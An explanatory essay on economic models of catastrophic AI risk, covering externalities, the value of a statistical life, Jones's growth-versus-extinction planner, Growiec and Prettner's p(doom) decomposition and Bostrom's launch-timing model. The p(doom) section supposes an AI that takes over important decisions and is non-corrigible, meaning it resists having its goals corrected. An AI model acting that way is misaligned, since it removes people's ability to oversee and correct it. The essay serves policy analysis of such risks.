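# Why AI developers may accept more catastrophic risk than society would: the economic models

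## Externalities, social planners and the price of a risk of death

A few companies decide how fast the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems advance and how much care goes into making them safe. If one of those systems caused a catastrophe, at worst human extinction, the loss would fall on everyone, including people who never used the product or owned a share in the company. Economists have built formal models of how much risk a company would run if it acted in its own interests, how much society would want it to run, and why the two amounts differ. They mostly use old tools from the economics of pollution, insurance and road safety.

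*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of what it counts as the four biggest AI labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, all endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12, 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prompted this that morning with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls the risks serious and warns that a commercial race can make them worse. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in late November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI added that even a perfectly aligned system, meaning one that pursues the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and startups can't.

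The economists start from what a company stands to gain and lose, so their method doesn't depend on who is right about motives. Even a company whose head sincerely fears the technology has competitors. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

### Externalities and the planner

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The owner of a coal-burning power plant pays for the coal and wages and collects the money for the electricity. People downwind breathe the soot and some of them die early, but these harms don't appear in the owner's accounts. A filter on the chimney would cost the owner money and bring in almost nothing, so without a law the owner has little reason to fit one. Yet the benefits of controlling pollution can far exceed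 the cost. In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, the Harvard researcher Robinson cites estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that, in 2032 alone, controls under its fine-particle standard would cost about $590 million, bring benefits of over $22 billion and avert 2,000 or more deaths.

To determine how much soot is too much, economists imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who weighs the gains and losses of everyone affected. They use this planner to calculate the best outcome and measure how far actual behavior falls short of it. The best outcome still includes some soot, because people also want electricity.

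Both the owner and the planner decide by looking at the next unit, which is what economists mean by reasoning "at the margin". Suppose each ton of soot does $1,000 of harm, and that removing the first ton costs $100, the second $200, and so on upward. The planner keeps going as long as the next ton costs no more to remove than the harm it would do, and stops at ten tons. Now suppose the owner lives nearby and personally suffers a fifth of the harm, $200 a ton. The owner stops at two. (A tax of $800 a ton, equal to the harm to everyone else, would bring the owner up to ten.)

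The same reasoning applies to AI if a developer can choose its level of risk. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and is not a fixed chance like a roll of dice. A developer can lower the risk by moving more slowly or spending more on safety. Each further reduction presumably costs more than the one before, and the developer stops when the next one would cost more than it is worth to the developer.

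In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh writes the problem as MSB(M) > MPB(M), where M is the effort put into reducing the risk. The inequality means that one more unit of effort benefits society more than it benefits whoever pays for it. Leigh argues that this is because firms and states capture much of the gain from a powerful technology and bear only a fraction of the possible loss, while safety work also helps rivals and people not yet born. The result is a wedge, or difference, between the risk a developer would accept and the risk the planner would accept.

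The plant owner is an imperfect model for an AI developer because an owner can move upwind, whereas nobody at an AI company could escape human extinction. The company's staff and shareholders therefore bear some of the loss, and the gap between private and social cost depends on how much they bear.

### What a small risk of death is worth

To compare safety with money, the planner needs to measure deaths and dollars on one scale. Government agencies already use one, the value of a statistical life. The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains it with 100,000 people, each of whom would pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. That cut saves one life in the group on average, and the group would pay $10 million in total, so the value of a statistical life in this example is $10 million. The figure is a price for many small reductions in risk and doesn't measure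 what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Researchers estimate it partly from ordinary behavior, such as how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs and how much they spend on smoke detectors or car safety.

Official values of a statistical life vary. The EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated for each analysis. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Economic models of AI risk often use a round $10 million.

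In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is 1 percent of the $10 million value of a statistical life. This can reasonably exceed the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000, because the risk threatens all the years a person has left. Spread over 40 remaining years, $10 million comes to $250,000 per year. A 1 percent chance of losing those 40 years is an expected loss of 0.4 years, and 0.4 × $250,000 is also $100,000.

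This step extrapolates from smaller risks. According to the EPA, its rules typically change a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 1 percent risk is ten times that. People would probably pay less than simple multiplication suggests, because someone who actually had to hand over $100,000 would feel the last dollars more than the first. Other considerations would raise the number. The calculation leaves out future generations, and it treats a 1 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 1 percent of the population, which many people would dispute.

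The US government has also partly pulled back from pricing risks to life. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths avoided by cutting fine particles and ozone, calling its earlier estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Robinson objects that leaving out an uncertain benefit encourages people to treat it as zero. Her objection seems to apply to AI too, where the uncertainty is far greater, because a developer or government that declines to put a number on the risk will still make a decision that implies one.

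### Risk aversion and the ceiling on utility

Multiplying a probability by a dollar figure works reasonably well when the sums are small relative to a person's income. But advanced AI might multiply incomes many times over, and an extra dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one. Economists therefore translate consumption into utility, a number for how good a person's life is at that level of consumption. They then assume the planner maximizes expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

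Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a standard formula for this:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person and ū is a constant. The important parameter is γ (gamma), relative risk aversion, which sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

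The name comes from how people with different values of γ treat gambles. A coin toss that either doubles or halves a person's consumption for life would raise it by 25 percent on average. A person with γ = 1 is nonetheless indifferent to the bet, and a person with γ = 2 refuses it, because losing would lower their utility by twice as much as winning would raise it.

The constant ū is there because of death. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so a life worth living must come out above zero, and for γ above 1 the rest of the formula is always negative. The value of a statistical life determines how large ū has to be. If a year of life is worth $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, then a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption, and ū has to produce that six. With today's consumption set to 1, this makes ū equal to 6 when γ is 1, to 7 when γ is 2 and to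 6.5 when γ is 3. The formula then gives these utilities for a year of life:

| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 7.00 | 6.50 |

In the γ = 1 column, utility grows slowly but without limit as consumption rises. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of ū, because the negative term shrinks toward zero as consumption rises. At γ = 2, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is today, while death would take away all of its value, so a planner with a high γ accepts little risk of extinction in exchange for growth. The results depend heavily on γ, but nobody has observed people choosing between their lives and a hundredfold rise in consumption, so the lower rows of the table are extrapolations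 from choices over much smaller stakes.

### Danger over time

So far the risk has been a single gamble, but a danger that lasts for months or years is better described by a hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a simple case. If the hazard is 0.01 a month, it totals 0.12 after twelve months. The formula 1 − e^(−total hazard) converts that total into a chance of about 11 percent that catastrophe strikes during the year. The chance is slightly below 12 percent because later months add risk only if the catastrophe has not already happened. The gap between the total hazard and the probability widens with time. Five years at the same hazard give a total of 0.6 and a probability of 45 percent, and ten years give a probability of about 70 percent.

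The planner must also decide how much weight to give later years. Discounting shrinks future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Jones uses a factor of 0.99 a year in the 2025 paper, so a benefit 50 years away counts for about 60 percent of the same benefit now. Economists often discount by 3 to 5 percent a year, which is reasonable for streams of income but gives strange results for lives. Leigh points out in the Australian Treasury lecture that at 5 percent, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

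A constant yearly utility u, discounted forever at a rate ρ (rho), is worth u/ρ today. A constant extinction hazard h lowers this to u/(ρ + h), because the chance that humanity still exists shrinks at rate h. If ρ is 1 percent a year, a hazard of 1 percent a year halves the value of the future. If ρ is 5 percent, the same hazard reduces it by only a sixth. Two planners who agree about the size of the risk can therefore disagree about how much it matters because one is more impatient.

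The source of the hazard also matters. Gan borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard builds up while a given capability exists. For example, a model in use has more chances to do harm the longer people run it. Step hazard comes with each advance to a new capability, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far the developer advances rather than how fast. A pause in development stops step hazard while the pause lasts, but state hazard continues.

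This has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to slow down. Suppose that running today's model carries a hazard of 0.01 a month and that moving to the next one carries a single dose of 0.05. A developer who takes 12 months over the move accumulates 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, a probability of about 16 percent. Taking 24 months brings the total to 0.29, or about 25 percent. (The sum stops on the day the stronger model arrives. If that model is more dangerous to run, delay also puts off its danger, which counts in favor of going slower.)

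If the developer used the extra year for safety research that halved both hazards, averaged over the two years, the slower path would carry a risk of about 13.5 percent and beat the faster one. Amodei argues that a year or two of additional work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. It is unclear whether research could halve the hazards in that time because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

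## How much extinction risk a planner would accept for faster growth

With a utility function and a value for lost lives, the planner can weigh extinction against growth. Jones did this in the 2023 working paper that supplied the utility formula, and then in the published article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). If AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year but carried a small one-time chance of killing everyone, should society develop it, and how large a chance should it accept? Jones calls this the Oppenheimer question in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). The answer is a benchmark for developers, who take too much risk, in the economists' sense, when they take more than this planner would.

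Jones built two models. The planner decides how long to run a dangerous AI in the simple one, but only whether to run it in the richer one.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simple model, AI is the only source of growth. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces a constant extinction hazard δ (delta). After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones leaves out the passage of time, so once the planner picks T, humanity immediately faces the whole risk and, if it survives, consumes c per person forever.

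For N people with a constant yearly utility u(c), discounted at a rate ρ, the future is worth Nu(c)/ρ. Death counts as zero, so the planner chooses T to maximize

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

To find the best T, consider letting the AI run a little longer. Each extra year brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c) per person. In return consumption rises by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds the marginal utility u′(c), so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The planner carries on while the gain exceeds the cost and stops when the two are equal. Rearranging that equality gives the stopping rule:

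v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, about 6 for the average American today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar. The growth obtained per unit of risk, g/δ, stays fixed. The planner therefore starts the AI if v(c) is below g/δ and stops it once v(c) reaches g/δ.

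The rule does not depend on the population, N, or the discount rate, ρ. Doubling the population doubles both the gain from growth and the loss from extinction, because both affect everyone. Discounting shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion, because higher consumption and extinction would both affect every future year.

The philosopher Toby Ord found this surprising, since disagreements about extinction risk usually come down to the discount rate. His *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024) shows that the result holds more widely. If a technology multiplies utility at every date by the same factor k, the planner breaks even at a survival probability of 1/k, whatever the discount rate and however the population changes. The planner would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for a technology that made life twice as good, and up to 90 percent for one that made it ten times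 as good, which Ord calls a little disconcerting. But at γ = 2 even unlimited wealth makes life only one-sixth better, so k can't exceed 7/6, and the planner would never accept a risk above 1/7, or about 14 percent, for gains in consumption alone.

### Results for different levels of risk aversion

In the working paper's main example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year (g) and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction (δ), so the planner stops using AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

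With log utility, and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, at which point consumption has risen by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent growth that takes 40 years, and 40 years at a hazard of 1 percent carry a risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. This planner would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, income per person in the United States has risen only about 18-fold since 1870, and a factor of 55 is roughly the gap between American living standards and those in the least developed countries.

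With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and its slope u′(c) is 1/c². Dividing utility by c × u′(c), which is 1/c, gives v(c) = 7c − 1. This equals 6 at today's consumption of 1, as it should. The stopping rule is then 7c − 1 = 10, so c is 11/7, or 1.57. Consumption grows by 57 percent, which takes about 4.5 years and carries a 4.4 percent risk of extinction.

| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Years of AI | Risk of extinction |
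|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

In every row, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10, and the rows differ only in how much richer people must become before it reaches 10. With log utility, the value rises slowly, with the logarithm of consumption, while with γ = 2 it rises almost in proportion to consumption. Because the value of a year of life rises with consumption, a poor person would want to run the AI for longer than a rich one.

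The log planner also gains much more from the AI than the planner with γ = 2. Running the AI for 40 years raises the log planner's expected utility by 12 percent, from 6 to 0.67 × 10 = 6.7. For the planner with γ = 2, even the best use of the AI raises expected utility by only 1.4 percent, so refusing the technology would be a small mistake.

If the hazard doubles to 2 percent a year, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. At 1 percent, the log planner would run it for 40 years. When the log planner does use the AI, the running time is 1/δ − 60 years. A hazard of 1.5 percent gives about 7 years and a total risk just under 10 percent. A hazard of 0.5 percent gives a higher total risk, 50 percent, because the planner runs the safer AI for 140 years.

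### A single yes-or-no decision

The richer model needs no guess about the yearly hazard. The planner makes one decision, and if the answer is yes, everyone dies immediately with some probability. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. With it, consumption either grows at 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, an extreme version of what futurists call a singularity. The planner goes ahead if the risk is below the cutoff risk:

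cutoff risk = 1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI)

Jones adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive at each date. The discount rate minus the birth rate is 1 percent, and mortality adds another 1 percent, so this sum shrinks by 2 percent a year if consumption stays constant.

When γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. The constant 7, discounted forever at 2 percent, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The deduction 1/c starts at 1 and shrinks at the growth rate g, so its discounted total is 1/(0.02 + g). At 2 percent growth the deduction comes to 25, leaving total utility of 325. At 10 percent growth it comes to 8.3, leaving 341.7. The cutoff risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption removes the deduction and raises the cutoff to 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent.

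The working paper gives these cutoffs, with γ = 1.01 standing in for log utility:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values above 1. That seems right, since hardly anyone would accept a 93 percent chance of extinction for any amount of wealth.

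With γ = 2 or 3, infinite consumption is worth only slightly more than 10 percent growth, because growth that fast already brings people close to the ceiling on utility. Jones jokes in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2024) that at 10 percent growth "We're all going to be as rich as Bill Gates." Ordinary growth also brings people close to the ceiling, though later, so it lowers the cutoff for infinite consumption. At γ = 2, that cutoff would be Ord's 14 percent if consumption stood still without AI, and 2 percent growth halves it.

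The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on where γ lies between 1 and 2. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the value measured in people at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent for 10 percent growth and 17 percent for infinite consumption. Both cutoffs are higher than those for γ = 2 but far below those for log utility.

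### Why longer lives count so heavily

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. If it halved mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy would double to 200 years, and the highest extinction risk a planner would accept at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent.

Mortality enters the sum in the same place as the discount rate, so halving mortality lowers the 2 percent rate to 1.5 percent. The constant part of utility is then worth 7/0.015 = 466.7, up from 350. Subtracting the 8.7 deduction leaves 458, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. Almost all of that cutoff comes from longer lives. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff would still be about 26 percent.

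More consumption can raise utility from today's 6 to at most 7, but an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, and the number of years has no ceiling. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", and Markus' Academy (2023), a summary of a lecture Jones gave in a Princeton series, describes the choice as "lives vs lives". Dying from cancer and dying from AI are equally bad for an individual, so only the total risk matters. A planner who adds up individuals' prospects will therefore accept a considerable danger from AI if AI removes a larger danger from disease.

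The high cutoffs assume a very large medical benefit that people can get only by accepting the extinction risk. If biologists could halve mortality with safer tools over the next few decades, the dangerous AI's only medical benefit would be to make the cures available sooner.

Jones has since given somewhat different numbers. The 2025 slides, which summarize the published article, still have 33 percent for log utility, but they put the cutoff at "2% or less" for γ = 2 or 3, and at 25 percent for γ = 3 if mortality halves. The working paper had 4.9 percent for γ = 2, so Jones seems to have revised the richer model before publication. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of Jones's work, describes a version in which individuals discount their own later years at one rate and the planner discounts later generations at another. Houlden explains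 that if people discount their own future at 1 percent a year and consumption is infinite, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years gives a cutoff of 25 percent. This is because the value of a lifetime rises by a third, from 1/0.02 to 1/0.015, and the cutoff is 1 − 3/4. In both versions, the cutoff is about a third under log utility, a few percent with higher γ, and a quarter or more with higher γ and halved mortality.

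### Testing the assumptions

Jones calls the hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year "completely made up". A reader in the LessWrong forum thread *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objected that, with so many coefficients unknown or matters of opinion, the mathematics only formalizes what words could express just as well. The objection is fair for the exact percentages, and Jones told SIEPR that the results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. But without the arithmetic, it would have been hard to guess that infinite wealth is worth so little extra risk at γ = 2, or that halving mortality is worth so much.

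Setting the utility of death at zero is mostly a convention. Any other number would give the same results if the gap in utility between living and dying stayed the same, and the value of a statistical life fixes that gap. The results are sensitive to the size of the gap, and official values of a statistical life differ enough for this to matter. If a year of life were worth eight years' consumption today instead of six, the log planner in the simple model would stop after 20 years, at a total risk of 18 percent, and if it were worth ten, the planner would never start.

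A more questionable assumption, also used in pricing a 1 percent risk, is that extinction is no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view would lower the cutoffs. If the planner counted an additional loss from extinction, as large as everything people would have enjoyed without AI, the cutoff at γ = 2 and 10 percent growth would fall from 4.9 to 2.5 percent.

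The accepted risk also depends on how the planner values population size. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed when mortality falls. harsimony instead assumed that AI would raise population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, and the accepted risk rose from 30 to 52 percent. When harsimony then made each addition to the population count for less than the one before, the accepted risk fell to 36 percent under one formula and 8 percent under another. These exact figures deserve little weight, because the risk cutoff is a ratio of two utilities and depends on where zero lies. harsimony shifted that zero by setting today's population to 1 to simplify the algebra, on the mistaken grounds that shifting a utility function changes nothing.

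In both models, everyone has the same consumption, so AI's gains reach everybody equally. Another reader in the LessWrong thread called this "laughably naïve". If most of the gains went to people who were already rich, the gains would add less utility, and the planner would accept less risk to get them.

Jones has also come to doubt that the growth would arrive so quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that production depends on "weak links", the tasks that nobody has automated yet and that hold back everything else. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer, according to Jones's May 2026 slides. Harm can come sooner, because damaging one link may be enough to break the chain. For example, someone could use an AI that excels only at software engineering to hack the financial system.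 If the harm comes early and the growth comes late, a planner should accept less risk. In the richer model with γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 4.9 to about 2.3 percent if the extinction risk still comes at once but the 10 percent growth begins only after 20 more years at 2 percent.

### Growth without AI, and the option to wait

The simple model compares growth from AI with no growth, which overstates AI's benefit. Houlden instead lets consumption grow at 2 percent a year once the AI is off, and spreads the risk over time. With 10 percent growth from AI, a 1 percent annual extinction risk and γ = 1.01, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, which lowers the total risk from about 31 to 14 percent. With γ = 2 or 3, the planner never switches it on.

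The answer also depends on the discount rate again. With logarithmic utility, the stopping rule changes from 6 + log c = 10 to 6 + log c + 0.02/ρ = 8, where ρ is the discount rate. The right side is smaller because AI now adds only 8 percentage points to the growth people would get anyway. The new term on the left is the value of the growth that extinction would cut off. The planner runs the AI for 16 years if ρ is 5 percent, for 10 years if it is 2 percent, and not at all if it is 1 percent. Ord welcomed the agreement between people who discount the future and people who don't, but that agreement depends on Jones's assumption that growth stops when the AI does.

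Jones's cutoffs also leave out the option to make AI safer before using it, because they compare AI now with no AI ever. Ord compares the planner to someone dying of thirst, who might reasonably pay a million dollars for a bottle of water but would be foolish to do so next to a shop selling bottles for a dollar. Most people who worry about extinction from AI want developers to build it more slowly and carefully, and few want to give it up forever. Jones agrees that it may be best to wait as long as the risk can still be lowered, and says that calculations like these apply once the risk can't be lowered further.

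The richer model gives a rough estimate of how much a planner loses by waiting. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, delaying the AI by a year reduces the total value of the future by about 0.2 percent, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. With log utility, the growth is worth more, and the delay must lower the probability by about 0.7 points. A planner might well accept a 4 percent risk if the only alternative were never to have the technology, and still prefer to wait several years to reduce the risk to 3 percent.

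Houlden's own calculations are less favorable to a pause. They assume that AI brings 30 percent growth a year and that waiting six months lowers its hazard from 1 percent a year to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9 percent. The largest gain was 3.27 percent of the value of the future, and typical losses were around 0.4 percent. Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting, and at first found that most planners shouldn't pause at all. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind that result, and the corrected results include worthwhile pauses missing from the original. All these calculations assume that the hazard falls simply because time passes. Houlden doubts this and thinks a pause would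 need to come with investment in safety research.

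## How the answer changes with longer lives, future people and delay

The cutoffs in Jones's working paper depend on assumptions about the value of life, whose welfare counts and the effects of delay. Changing these assumptions can move the cutoff from a fraction of 1 percent to more than 90 percent.

### A planner who stops at 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a very strict planner. "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in human extinction or something about as bad, and they split it into four steps. An AI arrives that does every economically valuable task better than people (probability p₁). It takes over the important decisions (p₂). Its goals may conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃). If they don't, the AI may still be "non-corrigible" (p₄), meaning that it can't correct its goals when circumstances change. This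 gives

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each step has a 50 percent chance, p(doom) is 12.5 percent plus 6.25 percent, or about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner would tolerate and don't try to estimate the true p(doom).

In their model, explosive growth requires the takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The planner chooses between 1.75 percent growth with people in charge and much faster growth under an AI that might kill everyone. With 30 percent growth, γ = 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner accepts an immediate one-off risk of at most 0.28 percent. The planner would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone only if it did so at least 196 years after the takeover. These two results are nearly equivalent, because at 3 percent discounting the years after year 196 make up about 0.28 percent of the value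 of the future. For a danger that strikes after 50 years, the planner accepts a risk of up to 1.2 percent. If the hazard keeps rising as people get richer, the planner never chooses the takeover.

These numbers are far below Jones's. At γ = 1.5, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent for 10 percent growth, and faster growth should raise it. The gap comes from the value placed on life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, whereas Jones fits utility to the value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner's published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years' consumption. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $17 million for each year of life, compared with Jones's $250,000. They appear to have entered consumption in dollars, which would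 set subsistence at one dollar a year. With Jones's value of life and everything else unchanged, the cutoff is about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent cutoff therefore seems to reflect an implausibly high value of life more than anything about AI.

Their finding about spending holds up better. They calculate how much consumption the planner would give up, every year forever, to remove the risk completely. They set γ = 1 and assume a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years. The planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption at every growth and discount rate they try, and 25 percent with 30 percent growth and 3 percent discounting. Using Jones's price of life lowers the 25 percent only to about 20. The figure in that case is so high partly because, at γ = 1, extinction would also deprive people of the enormous wealth that 30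 percent growth brings. These figures also assume that the spending removes the risk completely, which may not be possible.

### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He counts only people who already exist and compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and aging, and without a radical change in medicine everyone now alive will die too. A patient with severe heart disease might accept a considerable risk of dying in surgery in return for many more years of life.

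The simplest version assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, that superintelligence gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old if it goes well, and that it kills everyone at once if it goes badly. That death rate corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, so launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the risk of the bad outcome is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If the AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life also became twice as good, the cutoff would be 67 percent.

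These cutoffs, like Jones's, leave out the option to wait. Bostrom then adds it, with safety research lowering the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Take a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth a year. The first year's work removes about 2 percentage points. But in the model 1 person in 40 dies during that year, and since the launch would have had an 80 percent chance of saving them, the wait also costs about 2 points. The two nearly cancel, so the best wait is only 8 months. Some of the other results are:

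| Discount rate | Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| None | 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| None | 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 3% | 1% | No wait | No wait | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 3% | 10% | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
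| 3% | 50% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Impatience makes people more cautious here, because most of the extra life lies centuries away while the danger is immediate. At a 3 percent discount rate, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 to 44 percent. If life after the launch is also much better, impatience can have the opposite effect, since people want the better life sooner. Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less than the one before. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Even with these preferences, 3 percent discounting, and a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 21 percent.

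The paper's main advice is to develop the AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it. Its model assumes that safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test it. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25 percent for the next year, and at 5 percent or less after that. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends. The advice therefore depends on the guess that such a burst of progress will happen. It also assumes that someone can enforce the pause when deployment is most tempting, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

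Even if one accepts the premises, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Deaths of 170,000 a day come to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population, but the model has 2.5 percent of people dying each year. A constant rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan, but it moves deaths forward from old age to the next few years. With a more realistic death rate, the best wait in the 20 percent example is several years instead of 8 months. The average also hides a conflict between the old, who may not live to see a late launch, and the young, who have time to wait. Bostrom adds in his abstract that giving extra weight to the worse off shortens the timeline.

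The case for speed also weakens if medicine improves without superintelligence. When Bostrom assumes that the death rate falls to that of a 20-year-old before the launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 50 percent grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since a heart patient chooses only for themselves, while whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone, including people who would refuse the risk.

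Other critics reject the premise that only existing people count. Growiec and Prettner point out that new births can replace individuals who die, but nothing can replace humanity if it goes extinct. They cite evolutionary theorists' argument that natural selection should favor more aversion to a risk that hits everyone together than to an equal risk that hits people separately. This may explain why extinction seems worse than the same number of ordinary deaths, though the fact that an instinct evolved isn't by itself a reason to agree with it. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says an overall verdict would have to include such considerations.

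### Counting future generations

It would be natural to expect a planner who cares about future generations to accept much less risk. Jones finds that this is true only if AI leaves lifespans alone. When AI brings infinite consumption but no medical gains, and γ is above 1, the cutoff is

1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

The value of a year of life, v, is 6, and growth without AI, g₀, is 2 percent. The effective discount rate, r, is the ordinary discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. At γ = 2 and r = 2 percent, the formula gives 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1 percent, which matches Jones's main results. The cutoff falls toward zero as r does, because AI only gets people to the ceiling on utility sooner, and a patient planner won't risk an endless future for that.

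Jones then lowers r from 2 to 0.55 percent, and compares an AI that leaves mortality at 1 percent a year with one that halves it. The cutoffs change as follows:

| γ | Mortality unchanged | Mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% → 91.0% | 95.1% → 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% → 3.1% | 30.4% → 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% → 0.9% | 26.9% → 91.0% |

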